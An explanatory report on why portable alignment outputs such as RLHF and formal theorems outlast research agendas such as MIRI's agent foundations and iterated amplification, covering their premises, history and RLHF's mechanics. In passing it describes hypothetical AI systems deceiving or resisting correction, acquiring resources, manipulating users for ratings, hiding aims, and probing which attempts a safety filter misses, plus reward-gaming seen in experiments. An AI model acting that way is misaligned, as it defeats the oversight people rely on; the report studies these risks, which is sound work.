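# Why portable tools and formal results outlast ambitious alignment agendas

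## Agendas, their core bets, and the outputs they leave behind

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Researchers distinguish it from work on capabilities, which concerns what a system is able to do. For example, writing working software is a capability, while alignment concerns whether the program writes the software its user wanted or something that merely passes the user's checks. The field grew out of worry about future systems more able than their makers, and it now also covers existing chatbots.

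Much alignment research belongs to an agenda, a research programme that aims at a full solution or a large part of one. An agenda contains a picture of what will go wrong and why, a core bet, a plan of work, and outputs, which are the methods, theorems, datasets, programs and concepts the work produces. The core bet is the premise that the agenda cannot give up without becoming a different agenda. No agenda has yet delivered a full solution, but people who never believed in an agenda have used some of its outputs. It is not obvious why they used those outputs and not others.

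### Agent foundations, 2014 to 2017

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published an agenda in December 2014 that explicitly sets out all four components. According to an update to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), MIRI renamed the agenda "Agent Foundations" in 2016 to distinguish it from a second one it was starting.

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) start from the observation that more resources help with nearly any goal. A system much cleverer than people would therefore have a reason to acquire resources that people are using, whatever its goal was, and a reason to deceive or resist anyone trying to correct it. They call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, and they doubt that testing can establish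 that a system is aligned. Their example is a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary search program had to make an oscillator. Its solution used the tracks on a circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation of only the parts of the board that seemed relevant would not have predicted this.

They also want a formal understanding, which has two parts: knowing precisely what problem the system is supposed to solve, and knowing why this particular system should be expected to solve it. The second part has to wait until someone builds such a system, but the first is theory that people can work on now. They compare this theory to the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play the game, since no move follows necessarily from a position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of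 possible moves and backtracks. Nobody can build the full tree, but programmers can judge practical shortcuts against this ideal.

Soares and Fallenstein's core bet is that theory must come before advanced AI, as Shannon's work on chess came before chess programs. They grant that in ordinary engineering the application often precedes the theory, but claim that where mistakes can cost lives "it is crucial that certain theoretical insights come first." A reader can agree that advanced AI is dangerous and still reject this, for example by thinking that engineers will make systems safe by testing and repairing them as they go. The bet also depends on finishing the theory in time. They say early work helps whether smarter-than-human systems are ten years away or a hundred, but concede that it may turn out to be irrelevant.

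The plan was to choose problems that were tractable, that few others were studying, that bore on alignment in particular, and that nobody could safely hand over to an AI. Six topics passed:

- how an agent should model a world of which it is itself a part;
- what makes a decision the best one available (decision theory);
- how to reason about logical facts one has not yet worked out;
- how to trust an agent smarter than oneself, whose actions one cannot compute in advance;
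- how to build an agent that accepts correction;
- how to have a system learn what people value.

A typical problem is how to reason about logical facts that have not been proved. Imagine a box containing a complex machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Standard probability theory allows uncertainty about which machine is in the box. But it requires anyone who knows the exact machine to be certain where the ball will land, because $P(\varphi) \le P(\psi)$ must hold whenever $\varphi$ logically implies $\psi$, however long the proof. Real reasoners can run out of time before they find the proof. MIRI's best-known account of what good probabilities look like for such reasoners is a theorem called logical induction, published in 2016.

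### Portable outputs, and what counts as outlasting

MIRI listed six supporting papers with the agenda, one for each area, and most of them set out open problems. Soares and Fallenstein also cite a finished result about the prisoner's dilemma, by Mihály Bárász and colleagues in 2014. In that game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Bárász and colleagues considered players that are programs, which can read each other's source code and act on what they can prove about it. Some of these programs cooperate with each other in a single round without being exploitable. The work included an implementation in the programming language Haskell.

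An output is portable if someone who rejects the agenda's core bet can use it. Someone who thinks agent foundations was entirely a mistake can still check that proof and run that code. The open problems are less portable, because a precise statement of an unsolved question about ideal agents is useful mainly to readers who already think somebody must answer it before building real ones. A single topic can produce both more and less portable outputs. For example, the formal problem of correctable agents is to find a utility function, a numerical scoring of outcomes, under which the agent changes its preferences on demand and has no incentive to cause or prevent the change. That problem is hard to use without the rest of the agenda, but people can easily use the word "corrigibility" on its own to mean an agent's openness to correction.

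An output's portability has to be judged by features visible at publication: whether it can be stated without the agenda's core bet, whether an outsider can check it, and whether it works without the agenda's other components. If "portable" simply meant "widely used later", the claim that portable outputs last would be true by definition.

In this report, an output outlasts its agenda when people who do not share the agenda's core bet use it. Merely citing it does not count as use. It also does not count when the original researchers continue the agenda elsewhere, as MIRI's agent foundations team did after leaving the institute in 2024.

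### How agendas fade

An agenda may fade because its bet is refuted, because AI develops in a direction its researchers did not plan for, or because they leave.

Alignment agendas are rarely refuted outright; more often, their researchers stop believing in them. "Theory must come before safe AI" is a claim about necessity, so only a safe, smarter-than-human system built without the theory could strictly refute it. In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort from agent foundations to new, engineering-heavy research directions. Three years later its director, Nate Soares, wrote that these had "largely failed", and MIRI quoted his explanation that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope left to keep their main efforts there. This is the closest MIRI has come to a bet that did not work out, though Soares was reporting lost confidence, not the result of a decisive experiment.

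Agent foundations faded mostly because AI advanced quickly in a different direction. *2017 Updates and Strategy* reported that senior MIRI staff had concluded that general AI was likely to arrive sooner than they had thought. When MIRI announced in 2024 that the agent foundations team would leave, it explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had grown pessimistic about significant results "within the relevant timeframes". The rapid progress came from neural networks, and most of the outputs in later sections are tools for them, so the basics of neural networks are worth setting out.

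A neural network is a chain of numerical operations with adjustable constants called weights. The input becomes a list of numbers, and each layer turns one list into the next, $h_{k+1} = f_k(h_k)$, until the last layer produces the output. The intermediate lists $h_k$ are the network's activations. Because activations vary with the input, while weights are fixed after training, activations are the natural place to look for what the network is computing at a given moment, and a place to intervene.

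A language model is a network that takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next word, or fragment of a word. To pretrain one, engineers run it over an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjust the weights $\theta$ slightly to reduce $-\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$, a penalty that is large when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. The model learns grammar and facts, without being taught them explicitly, to the extent that they help prediction. A pretrained model is good at continuing text but not especially good at doing what it is asked, since a plausible continuation of a question may be another question.

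Training on a reward is a common next step. The model produces a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the response receives a score $r(x,y)$, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The score need not measure what people want, and the model may find responses that score well for bad reasons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer.

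None of this required a theory of ideal agents. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had himself written agent foundations papers, used the term "prosaic AGI" for the possibility of general AI built without any fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. In *What just happened?*, a critical history of the field, former OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo thinks events have borne Christiano out. But Ngo does not conclude that agent foundations was wrong, and he now hopes to use it to align neural networks that other people build without understanding them. On his account, the field can no longer expect theory to arrive before the systems, but the theory may still be useful.

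Agendas also end for reasons that have little to do with the merit of their ideas. MIRI's second agenda, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", was a priority for about a year. MIRI confirmed in *2017 in Review* (2018) that it had cut back the work, and Issawiki's *Agent foundations* attributes the cancellation to the departure of two researchers, Jessica Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire, though this is only one wiki's account. OpenAI's Superalignment team is a better documented case. OpenAI launched it in 2023 with the aim of solving alignment in four years, and disbanded it in 2024 after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Leike said that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) reported that several more safety researchers had left by August, including Collin Burns and Jeffrey Wu.

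How an agenda ends should affect which of its outputs remain usable. If its core bet is refuted, any output that relied on the bet is in doubt. If AI develops in another direction, the agenda's theorems remain true but may describe systems nobody is building. If its researchers leave, their published work remains valid, but its future depends on whether others can use it without their help.

### Productive mistakes

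In *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (2022), Adam Shimi, then a researcher at the alignment company Conjecture, argued that this sort of salvage is how research normally works. He would not bet on any existing alignment proposal, but he thinks the field is making progress anyway. His title adapts a remark by the mathematician Goro Shimura, who said that his friend Yutaka Taniyama had a gift for making mistakes "mostly in the right direction". Shimi thinks most ideas on the way to a solution are inadequate, and later researchers correct them, adapt them, or throw them away "except for a small bit".

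Shimi finds value in his contemporaries' work even where he disagrees with it. Alex Turner had proved theorems about when agents tend to seek power. Shimi suspects that they leave out how agents spend power, and that the goals they cover may not match how goals arise in practice, but he credits the formal treatment with revealing those subtleties. He also disputes the constraints, the framing and every proposed solution of eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, but he values the arguments it provoked.

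This is close to the pattern at issue here, but what Shimi keeps is mostly insight, such as a better framing or a clearer sense of where the difficulty lies. Those insights benefit other alignment researchers who share much of his outlook, and he notes that the people he discusses all accept the same basic account of why alignment is hard. A tool survives in a different way when it is used by engineers who have never heard of that account. His historical evidence is also thin, because he draws it from ideas that turned out well. One commenter bet that plenty of ideas that looked like garbage at the start really were garbage, and asked whether the hidden successes had shared any quality that people could have recognised at the time. Shimi's essay does not offer one, but portability is a candidate.

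The same commenter's harder objection was that alignment researchers need to solve a particular problem, so it is not enough for their ideas to be "useful for something". In most of science, by contrast, it is fine if a failed attempt at one problem ends up solving another. If the objection is right, an output may long outlast its agenda without bringing alignment any closer.

### Four candidate causes

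There are four proposed explanations for why some outputs last when the agendas behind them do not:

- **Premises.** A full solution works only if many claims are true together, while a single method or theorem usually asks its user to accept far fewer.
- **Separability.** Some outputs have an interface, meaning fixed inputs and outputs, so that people can lift them out of one system and put them into another.
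- **Legibility.** Mainstream machine learning researchers take up results stated in the tasks, metrics and vocabulary they already use.
- **Adoption cost.** People try what they can try cheaply, and a tool that shows its worth in an afternoon gets more trials than one that demands a year of study.

These overlap, and a given success may owe something to all of them.

Whether portable work really lasts longer is disputed. People remember the portable tools that caught on and forget the ones nobody picked up, which would make portability seem to matter more than it does. Companies also adopt what improves their products. Ngo says little distinguishes the early work on RLHF from what someone interested only in capabilities would have done. If so, it survived more because of commercial demand than because of how alignment researchers designed it. He also argues, in a passage quoted in *Did the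 alignment community underestimate its power*, that the field gave up clear thinking about general AI to conform to machine learning's way of seeing things. If he is right, legibility helps an output last partly by changing what researchers choose to work on.

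## Why a full solution needs more premises than any of its parts

The simplest of the four explanations is that a full solution needs more premises than any of its parts. These premises concern how AI systems learn, what people can judge, and how much extra cost developers will bear.

### The conjunction argument

Suppose a solution works only if the premises $A_1, \dots, A_n$ are all true. Let $p_i$ be the probability that $A_i$ is true given that all the premises before it are true. Then

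$$P(\text{whole}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n .$$

The premises can go in any order, so the $k$ premises that a part of the solution also needs can go first. The part works with probability $p_1 \times \dots \times p_k$, and the whole works with that probability multiplied by $p_{k+1} \times \dots \times p_n$. No factor is greater than 1, so the whole can never be more likely to work than the part. With six premises at 0.7 each, the whole works with probability $0.7^6 \approx 0.12$, while a part that needs two of them works with probability $0.7^2 = 0.49$.

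The same calculation can describe how many people will accept an idea. If 70% of researchers accept each premise, and their opinions on different premises are unrelated, 12% accept all six and 49% accept any given two. This version matters more for adoption, because agendas are rarely refuted and most people who ignore one do so because they don't believe one of its premises.

Parts also probably get more chances to succeed, because one person can try out a method, while testing a full solution means building an advanced AI system around it. If ten people each put the same part to a different use, and each use independently has a 0.1 chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$. Parts benefit from this only if people try them more often than full solutions, since ten independent agendas, each with a 0.12 chance of solving alignment, would have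 a chance of about 0.7 of producing at least one solution. The two kinds of success also differ, because a part "succeeds" here if anybody finds it useful for anything.

### Iterated amplification

Real agendas do not come with a list of premises, so it helps to work through an example. Iterated amplification is a proposal for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge unaided. Other proposals include debate, a still-active agenda in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

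*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) starts with the training signal, which measures how well a model is doing. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph. But no person can reliably judge whether one design for a city's transit system is better than another, and waiting ten years to find out would make training very slow. Developers could train on a measurable substitute, such as users' reported satisfaction, but a capable system might then learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

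Their alternative repeats two steps. In the amplify step, a person $H$ answers a hard question with help from several copies of the current model $X$. $H$ breaks the question into subquestions, the copies answer them, and $H$ decides on a final answer. For the transit system, the subquestions might concern cost, reliability and which groups of passengers each design serves badly. $H$ and the copies form a composite system, $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$. In the distil step, engineers train $X$ to predict the composite's answer without asking subquestions. The improved $X$ then helps $H$ with harder questions.

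At first $X$ answers at random, so the composite is no better than the person alone. $X$ then learns to copy the person's simple answers, the person uses $X$'s answers to handle slightly harder questions, and $X$ learns to answer those too. If all goes well, the final model approximates an enormous team of copies of the person. The breakdown into subquestions only generates training data, so the model does not have to work like a team internally.

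The experiments were small and used five artificial tasks. One was to say where an item ends up after the same shuffle of 64 items is repeated up to 64 times. The question for $2k$ shuffles splits into two questions about $k$ shuffles, first where the item goes and then where an item in that place goes. A hand-written program served as $H$ and supplied this kind of decomposition. A second model learned to predict the program's decisions, so training did not require calling the program for every example. Amplification learned the tasks almost as quickly as ordinary training on correct answers, with roughly twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program for each task, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct examples.

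Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that, because a program did the decomposing, their results could not show whether people can break down interesting real tasks or whether a model could learn messy real decompositions. The experiments show that the training loop is stable when a good decomposition exists.

To work as a full solution, the scheme needs at least six premises. Some come from the paper, and others come from a written exchange between Christiano and Yudkowsky about Christiano's informal descriptions of the scheme.

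The amplify step needs two:

- A person coordinating several copies of the model does better than one copy alone. The paper calls this the key assumption.
- Combining the copies does not create a process that pursues ends nobody in it intended.

The distil step needs three:

- The training questions cover all the subquestions that will come up, as well as the questions people care about.
- The model imitates the composite well enough to be useful in the next round.
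- The trained model has not acquired aims of its own that show up only in unfamiliar situations.

The last premise is that the scheme as a whole does not add so much overhead that a less careful developer finishes first. Christiano thought that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly make the scheme fail.

Suppose someone has a task with no answer key but an obvious way of dividing it up, and wants only a model that does the task. They need just three premises: coordination helps on this task, the training questions cover the subquestions, and the model learns from the results. The other three premises are irrelevant, at least while the model is too weak to be dangerous. At 0.7 each, three premises have a joint probability of 0.34, nearly three times the figure for the full scheme. Training on people's judgements, the idea behind RLHF, requires even less because it needs no decomposition,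 and RLHF is what the companies kept. Ngo writes in *What just happened?* that the theoretical merits of amplification and its rivals were "immediately decoupled" from the engineering that their inventors went on to do.

### Where Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed

Yudkowsky concentrated on the premise about combining copies. He accepted that a perfect imitation of a well-meaning person would be well-meaning, and he liked the scheme for that reason. But he thought that a large group of such imitations, each doing a small piece of the work, might not be. He compared it to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese holds a conversation in Chinese by following written rules for manipulating symbols. The room as a whole does something the man does not understand. In the same way, a well-meaning imitation cannot steer the larger process if it cannot see what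 that process is for.

Yudkowsky's test case was a sequence of agents who each work for a single day, starting out with arithmetic and able to learn algebra by evening. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks that relies on calculus. He could see them doing it only by blindly carrying out the steps of a larger algorithm that was smart enough to invent it. Their good intentions would then not affect the algorithm's goals.

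Christiano replied that he had never assumed that a system made of aligned parts is aligned. He thought misalignment comes from particular optimization pressures, meaning searches for whatever scores well on some measure. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimization internally, combine them in a way that adds capability but no harmful optimization, and repeat. He accepted that if the combined agents end up running a harmful search, the scheme has achieved nothing. He thought the remaining disagreement was about whether difficult thinking can be divided into pieces, and he hoped to settle it by finding simple tasks on which the two of them expected different results.

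The 2018 experiments could not do this. Christiano and colleagues defend their key assumption by arguing that human organizations often outperform individuals despite office politics, which copies of a model do not have to deal with. They add that the collaboration only has to help a little, since a composite that is 10% better than a single copy is still worth learning from. This argument reasonably supports the premise that coordination makes a system more capable. It gives little support to the premise that Yudkowsky attacked, because organizations sometimes do things that hardly any of their members would have chosen. In *What just happened?*, Ngo broadly sides with Yudkowsky, saying that the scheme hides the hard part of the problem in the interactions between the copies.

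Researchers can use amplification to train a model on shuffles without resolving this dispute, but they need to resolve it if they propose amplification as a way to align a system more capable than any person.

### How large is the gap?

The figure of 0.12 is an illustration, not an estimate. It comes from choosing six premises and giving each the same middling probability, and both choices can be disputed.

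The main example in *multiple stage fallacy*, an article on an error that Yudkowsky has warned against, is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver named six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2%. By late March Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 75%. Silver may have been right that Trump was a long shot in August, but he wrongly assumed that the last two stages would look just as hard if Trump passed the first four.

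Yudkowsky identifies three errors people make when they estimate an event's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its stages. They don't imagine that the earlier stages have really succeeded, which should change their estimates for the later ones. They treat a stage as necessary when the event could happen without it. And they avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so adding enough stages can make nearly any event look improbable. He advises against using the method at all.

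In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, the blogger Jeff Kaufman (jefftk, 2016) argues that this goes too far. Yudkowsky had used Kaufman's estimate of the odds of cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, as a particularly bad example. Kaufman answered that his probabilities were conditional and that he knew of no serious alternative route to revival. He admitted that an early version had so many "other" failure categories that they alone added up to a 75% chance of failure, and that it is hard to imagine a surprising success fully enough. But businesses routinely estimate what fraction of people will get through a series of steps by estimating each step, and he says this works much better than guessing the total. His defence is convincing for processes with a track record at each step. Alignment agendas have none, so they are closer to Silver's case.

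Correlation has the same effect on the conjunction argument as it had on Silver's forecast. Here are the probabilities for a whole with six premises and a part with two, under different assumptions:

| Assumption | Whole (six premises) | Part (two premises) |
|---|---|---|
| Each premise 0.7, all independent | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Each premise 0.7, with an even chance that all six stand or fall together | 0.41 | 0.60 |
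| Each premise 0.7, perfectly correlated | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Each premise 0.95, all independent | 0.74 | 0.90 |

The part's advantage over the full solution shrinks as the premises become more correlated or more likely to be true, and it disappears if they are perfectly correlated. It never reverses as long as the part needs no premise that the full solution doesn't. But using a method in a new setting adds premises, such as that it works on the new data. The argument therefore supports expecting an advantage, but gives little indication of its size.

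Amplification's premises are probably somewhat correlated. Christiano told Yudkowsky that if researchers could reliably prevent harmful optimization, an imperfect imitation would be less competent but no less safe. If the premise about hidden aims held, the imitation premise would therefore be easier to satisfy. But one good idea would not settle all the premises. Christiano treated reliability as a hard problem in its own right, and said he would largely give up hope if someone convinced him it was impossible.

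An agenda with more components is not always less likely to work, because one component can catch the failures of another. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) remarks that the version of amplification based on imitation has "a number of moving parts", and then adds another, intermittent oversight, in which a person assisted by the model inspects the model during training. This oversight is meant to catch failures of training. If training goes well with probability 0.7, and oversight catches 0.7 of the cases where it does not, the probability of that premise rises to 0.91 and the product for the whole scheme rises from 0.12 to 0.15. A component lowers the odds when everything else depends on it.

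The figure for ten users has the opposite bias. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how estimates of the chance that at least one of several things happens can mislead in this way. If each use had a real chance of 0.02 instead of 0.1, the chance of at least one success would fall from 0.65 to 0.18. If all ten uses would fail for the same reason, the chance would be the same as for a single use. The same problem applies to rival agendas. Christiano remarked that most of the difficulties with his approach were also difficulties for the alternatives, so ten agendas amount to far fewer than ten independent attempts.

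### Agendas that change their premises

In the conjunction argument, an agenda is a fixed list of claims, but researchers revise their claims. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) described how this works (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Imre Lakatos*, 2016). He thought that the unit to judge was the research programme, a sequence of theories that share a hard core. The core is surrounded by a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses, which researchers are free to change. Predictions follow only from the core and the belt together, so a failed prediction shows that something in the combination is wrong but not which part. Researchers keep the core and change the belt.

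Mercury's orbit drifted in a way that Newton's mechanics could not explain unless some unknown body was pulling on the planet, and nobody found one. Astronomers kept the theory for decades anyway, until Einstein's replaced it. Lakatos thought they were right to keep it, even though it turned out to be wrong.

Iterated amplification has something like this structure. Its core assumption is that difficult thinking divides into pieces that a person can coordinate. The training method and the techniques for making a model reliable belong to the belt. The 2018 paper lists supervised learning, imitation learning and learning a reward as options for the training method. For reliability, Christiano had once suggested to Yudkowsky that training a very large collection of models and comparing their predictions might work. He later became pessimistic about that and more hopeful about verifying models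 and looking inside them. On a strict reading of the conjunction argument, losing that premise should have ended the scheme, but it continued.

An agenda can therefore survive a false premise if that premise has a substitute, and only the core bet has none. In the arithmetic, a premise in the belt should count as "some version of this works", which is more probable than any particular version. The distinction also suggests that portable outputs come from the replaceable components. Researchers who expect to swap a component have to describe it by what it does, and an outsider can use that description without accepting the core bet.

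Lakatos did not think researchers could defend a core forever. He called a programme progressive if its revisions predict surprising new facts and some of the predictions come true, and degenerating if the revisions only explain away failures. His standard example of degeneration was Marxism, whose followers, he said, had an explanation for every failed prediction. For an alignment agenda, the test would be whether a changed premise lets researchers do something they could not do before, which is harder to check when the agenda is about systems that do not exist yet.

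Alignment also differs from astronomy in having a deadline. Copernicus's theory implied that nearby stars should appear to shift as the Earth moves round the Sun. Astronomers could not detect the shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after he published, but the delay did no harm. If advanced AI arrives before researchers have repaired an agenda's belt of auxiliary assumptions, a sound core won't help. MIRI gave up on agent foundations largely for reasons like this.

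### What partial success is worth

So far the argument has been about whether something works. A separate asymmetry concerns how much it is worth when it works only partly.

Suppose a filter stops 90% of a model's harmful outputs. It would be very useful to a company selling a chatbot, because it cuts the number of harmful outputs by a factor of ten. But it would be close to useless for an agenda meant to stop a system that will make 20 attempts at something catastrophic, any one of which would be enough. If the filter's misses are independent, the chance that it stops all 20 is $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$, and the chance would be lower still if the system could learn which attempts the filter tends to miss.

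Yudkowsky's exchange with Christiano contains a similar example. Anyone can easily check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube by running it. It is much harder to check that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out mobile phone signals. Ordinary users are mostly content with the first check, but an agenda that has to guarantee the behaviour of a system cleverer than its makers needs both.

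Researchers disagree about whether alignment needs a guarantee. In the comments on *so you want to make marginal progress*, Ryan Greenblatt objected to the idea that research fields usually have one central problem. He said that most progress in medicine, mechanical engineering and the improvement of AI itself consists of small components that work slightly better and fit together easily. His opponent replied that those fields, unlike alignment, had already solved their central problems, and that partial results from today's methods would probably not carry over to whatever eventually solved alignment. Greenblatt was not persuaded. He thought that careful use of current methods, with a lot of experimentation, might reduce the risk of handing over to superintelligent AI to perhaps 25%.

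Greenblatt holds that a partial measure is valuable to an alignment agenda, as it is to a company, because it lowers the probability of something bad. His opponent holds that it is worth little until someone has solved the central problem. The second asymmetry is therefore strong for agendas like MIRI's and weak for agendas that aim only to reduce risk.

A mechanical engineer in the same discussion gave an example that doesn't fit neatly on either side. When engineers design something new, such as a surgical robot, the hard part is usually working out what it must do, and good components don't help if the requirements are wrong. In an established field, engineers already know the requirements, and small improvements matter. Even if a robot was designed to the wrong requirements, another engineer could still use its good gearbox in a different machine.

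## Separable parts: how learning from human feedback left its agenda

Engineers can move a gearbox to a different machine because it connects to the rest of the machine only through a shaft on each side and the bolts that hold its casing. These connections are its interface. An engineer who knows the shaft sizes, gear ratio and load limit doesn't need to know what the first machine was for. A system is modular if its parts connect only through interfaces, so that engineers can replace one part without redesigning the others.

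If separability helps outputs last, an output with an interface should be more likely to outlast its agenda than one without. RLHF is a good test case because its inventors meant it as a step towards scalable oversight, but companies adopted the method without the rest of the plan.

### Near-decomposable systems

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon explained why so many complex systems are modular. He imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who both make watches of a thousand parts and are often interrupted by telephone calls. Whenever one of them answers a call, whatever he was assembling falls apart. Tempus puts each watch together in one go, so he loses all his work on it. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch, so he loses only a few steps. If the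 chance of a call is 0.01 for each part added, Tempus finishes a watch on about one attempt in 23,000 ($0.99^{1000}$), and Hora finishes a unit of ten on about nine attempts in ten ($0.99^{10}$).

Tempus's chance of finishing a watch is the product of many probabilities, as is the chance that a solution with many premises works. The telephone interrupts Hora just as often, but he keeps the units he has finished. An agenda built the way Hora builds watches would leave usable pieces behind when its researchers left or lost confidence in it.

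Simon thought that the parts of real systems affect one another at least slightly. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within each part are much stronger than the interactions between parts. His example was a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Heat spreads quickly between the cubicles in a room and slowly from room to room. Over a few minutes, the temperature in one room hardly depends on the other rooms. Over days, it depends on the average temperatures of the other rooms, but not on how the temperature varies between their cubicles.

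### How RLHF works

RLHF begins with a pretrained language model, which generates several responses to a prompt. A person then picks the best one. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had people compare responses instead of grading them because people in early experiments struggled to give consistent grades on a fine scale, and tests on artificial tasks showed that comparisons were almost as useful.

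Training can involve millions of responses, too many for people to judge, which is why the scores come from a second model, the reward model $r_\theta$. The standard way to connect its scores with people's choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \frac{e^{r_\theta(x,y_w)}}{e^{r_\theta(x,y_w)}+e^{r_\theta(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

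Elo ratings in chess work in the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being the person's choice. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. To fit the reward model, engineers adjust $\theta$ to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible, which means minimising

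$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the response the person preferred and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. If the reward model puts the preferred response a point ahead, the penalty is 0.31. If it puts the preferred response a point behind, the penalty is 1.31.

Finally, engineers make a copy of the original model, $\pi$, and train it to maximise

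$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\,r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The subtracted term penalizes drift from the original model. It is large when $\pi$ often writes responses that $\rho$ would rarely write, and the constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues, who trained a model to write cheerful continuations of passages from books, expected it to write incoherent text without this penalty, because the reward covered only the style. The penalty also keeps responses similar to those the reward model learned from, where its scores are most reliable. Most of this work used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that raises the score in many small steps.

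The reward model learns from pairs of outputs, each labeled with the better one, and then scores new outputs. These are its only two connections to the rest of the system. Its loss has no term for who made the comparisons or why, and the training objective that uses its scores has no term for where they came from.

The parts were visibly separable at publication. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) brought the method to modern neural networks. In it, Christiano, Leike and colleagues wrote that once the reward model supplies the rewards, an engineer can use "any RL algorithm that is appropriate for the domain". They used one algorithm for Atari games and another for simulated robots, mostly with settings that already worked on ordinary tasks. Someone who rejected every idea about supervising superhuman AI could still have used the method in 2017.

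The parts are only nearly separable, though. People compare outputs from the current model, and the reward model learns from those comparisons. As training continues, the model changes and produces outputs unlike any the reward model has seen. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, one agent learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score them, and it repeated the same rally indefinitely.

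They dealt with this by running everything at once, so that people judged new behaviour while the agent was still learning. Ziegler and colleagues did the same for summarising text and found it painful. A bug in data collection, the reward model or the training of the language model would stop all three, and by the time they spotted a careless labeller, the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers. They recommended instead collecting a batch of comparisons, fitting the reward model, freezing it, training the language model against it, and then collecting more comparisons from the new model. Engineers could then work on the reward model alone. This closely matches Simon's building, because the parts hardly affect each other within a batch but do from one batch to the next.

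### From Atari to InstructGPT

Learning a reward from people's rankings was already established in 2017. Christiano and colleagues cited more than a dozen earlier papers and said their algorithm took the same basic approach as two of them, in which Riad Akrour and colleagues had worked on much smaller problems. Christiano's group contributed a way to make the approach work with large neural networks using a practical amount of human feedback.

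In their experiments, contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and said which showed better behaviour, usually within five seconds. On eight simulated robotics tasks, with 700 comparisons each, the agents nearly matched ones that could see the true reward. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, the results were more mixed. The agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro it did better than ordinary reinforcement learning, because the contractors gave credit for any progress towards overtaking another car.

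The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their own time. It's hard to see how anyone would write a formula that rewards a backflip. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did, and each experiment took 30 minutes to five hours of human time. For an Atari game, the researchers estimated that computing cost about $25 and labour about $36 at the US minimum wage.

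Ziegler and colleagues moved the method to language, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights. They needed only 5,000 comparisons to train the style of its continuations, and labellers preferred the trained model's cheerful or descriptive continuations to the original model's more than 85% of the time. Summarising was harder. After 60,000 comparisons the model mostly copied whole sentences from the article. Labellers preferred its summaries to ones written by people 96% of the time on one dataset and 84% on the other, but they slightly preferred the article's first three sentences to the model's summaries. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and a hurried labeller can easily check accuracy by looking for copied text. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labellers had evaluated something other than the quality the researchers wanted the model to learn.

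One risk of a narrow interface is that a choice made for a bad reason looks the same as one made for a good reason, because the interface transmits only the choices.

In 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI published a follow-up on summarisation. Christiano, who ran the team, later described it as polishing the result until it seemed ready for use in products. The product was InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the same steps to GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, and to the wide range of requests that customers typed into it. About 40 contractors wrote example responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 directly on them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses gives $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so nine responses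 supplied 36.

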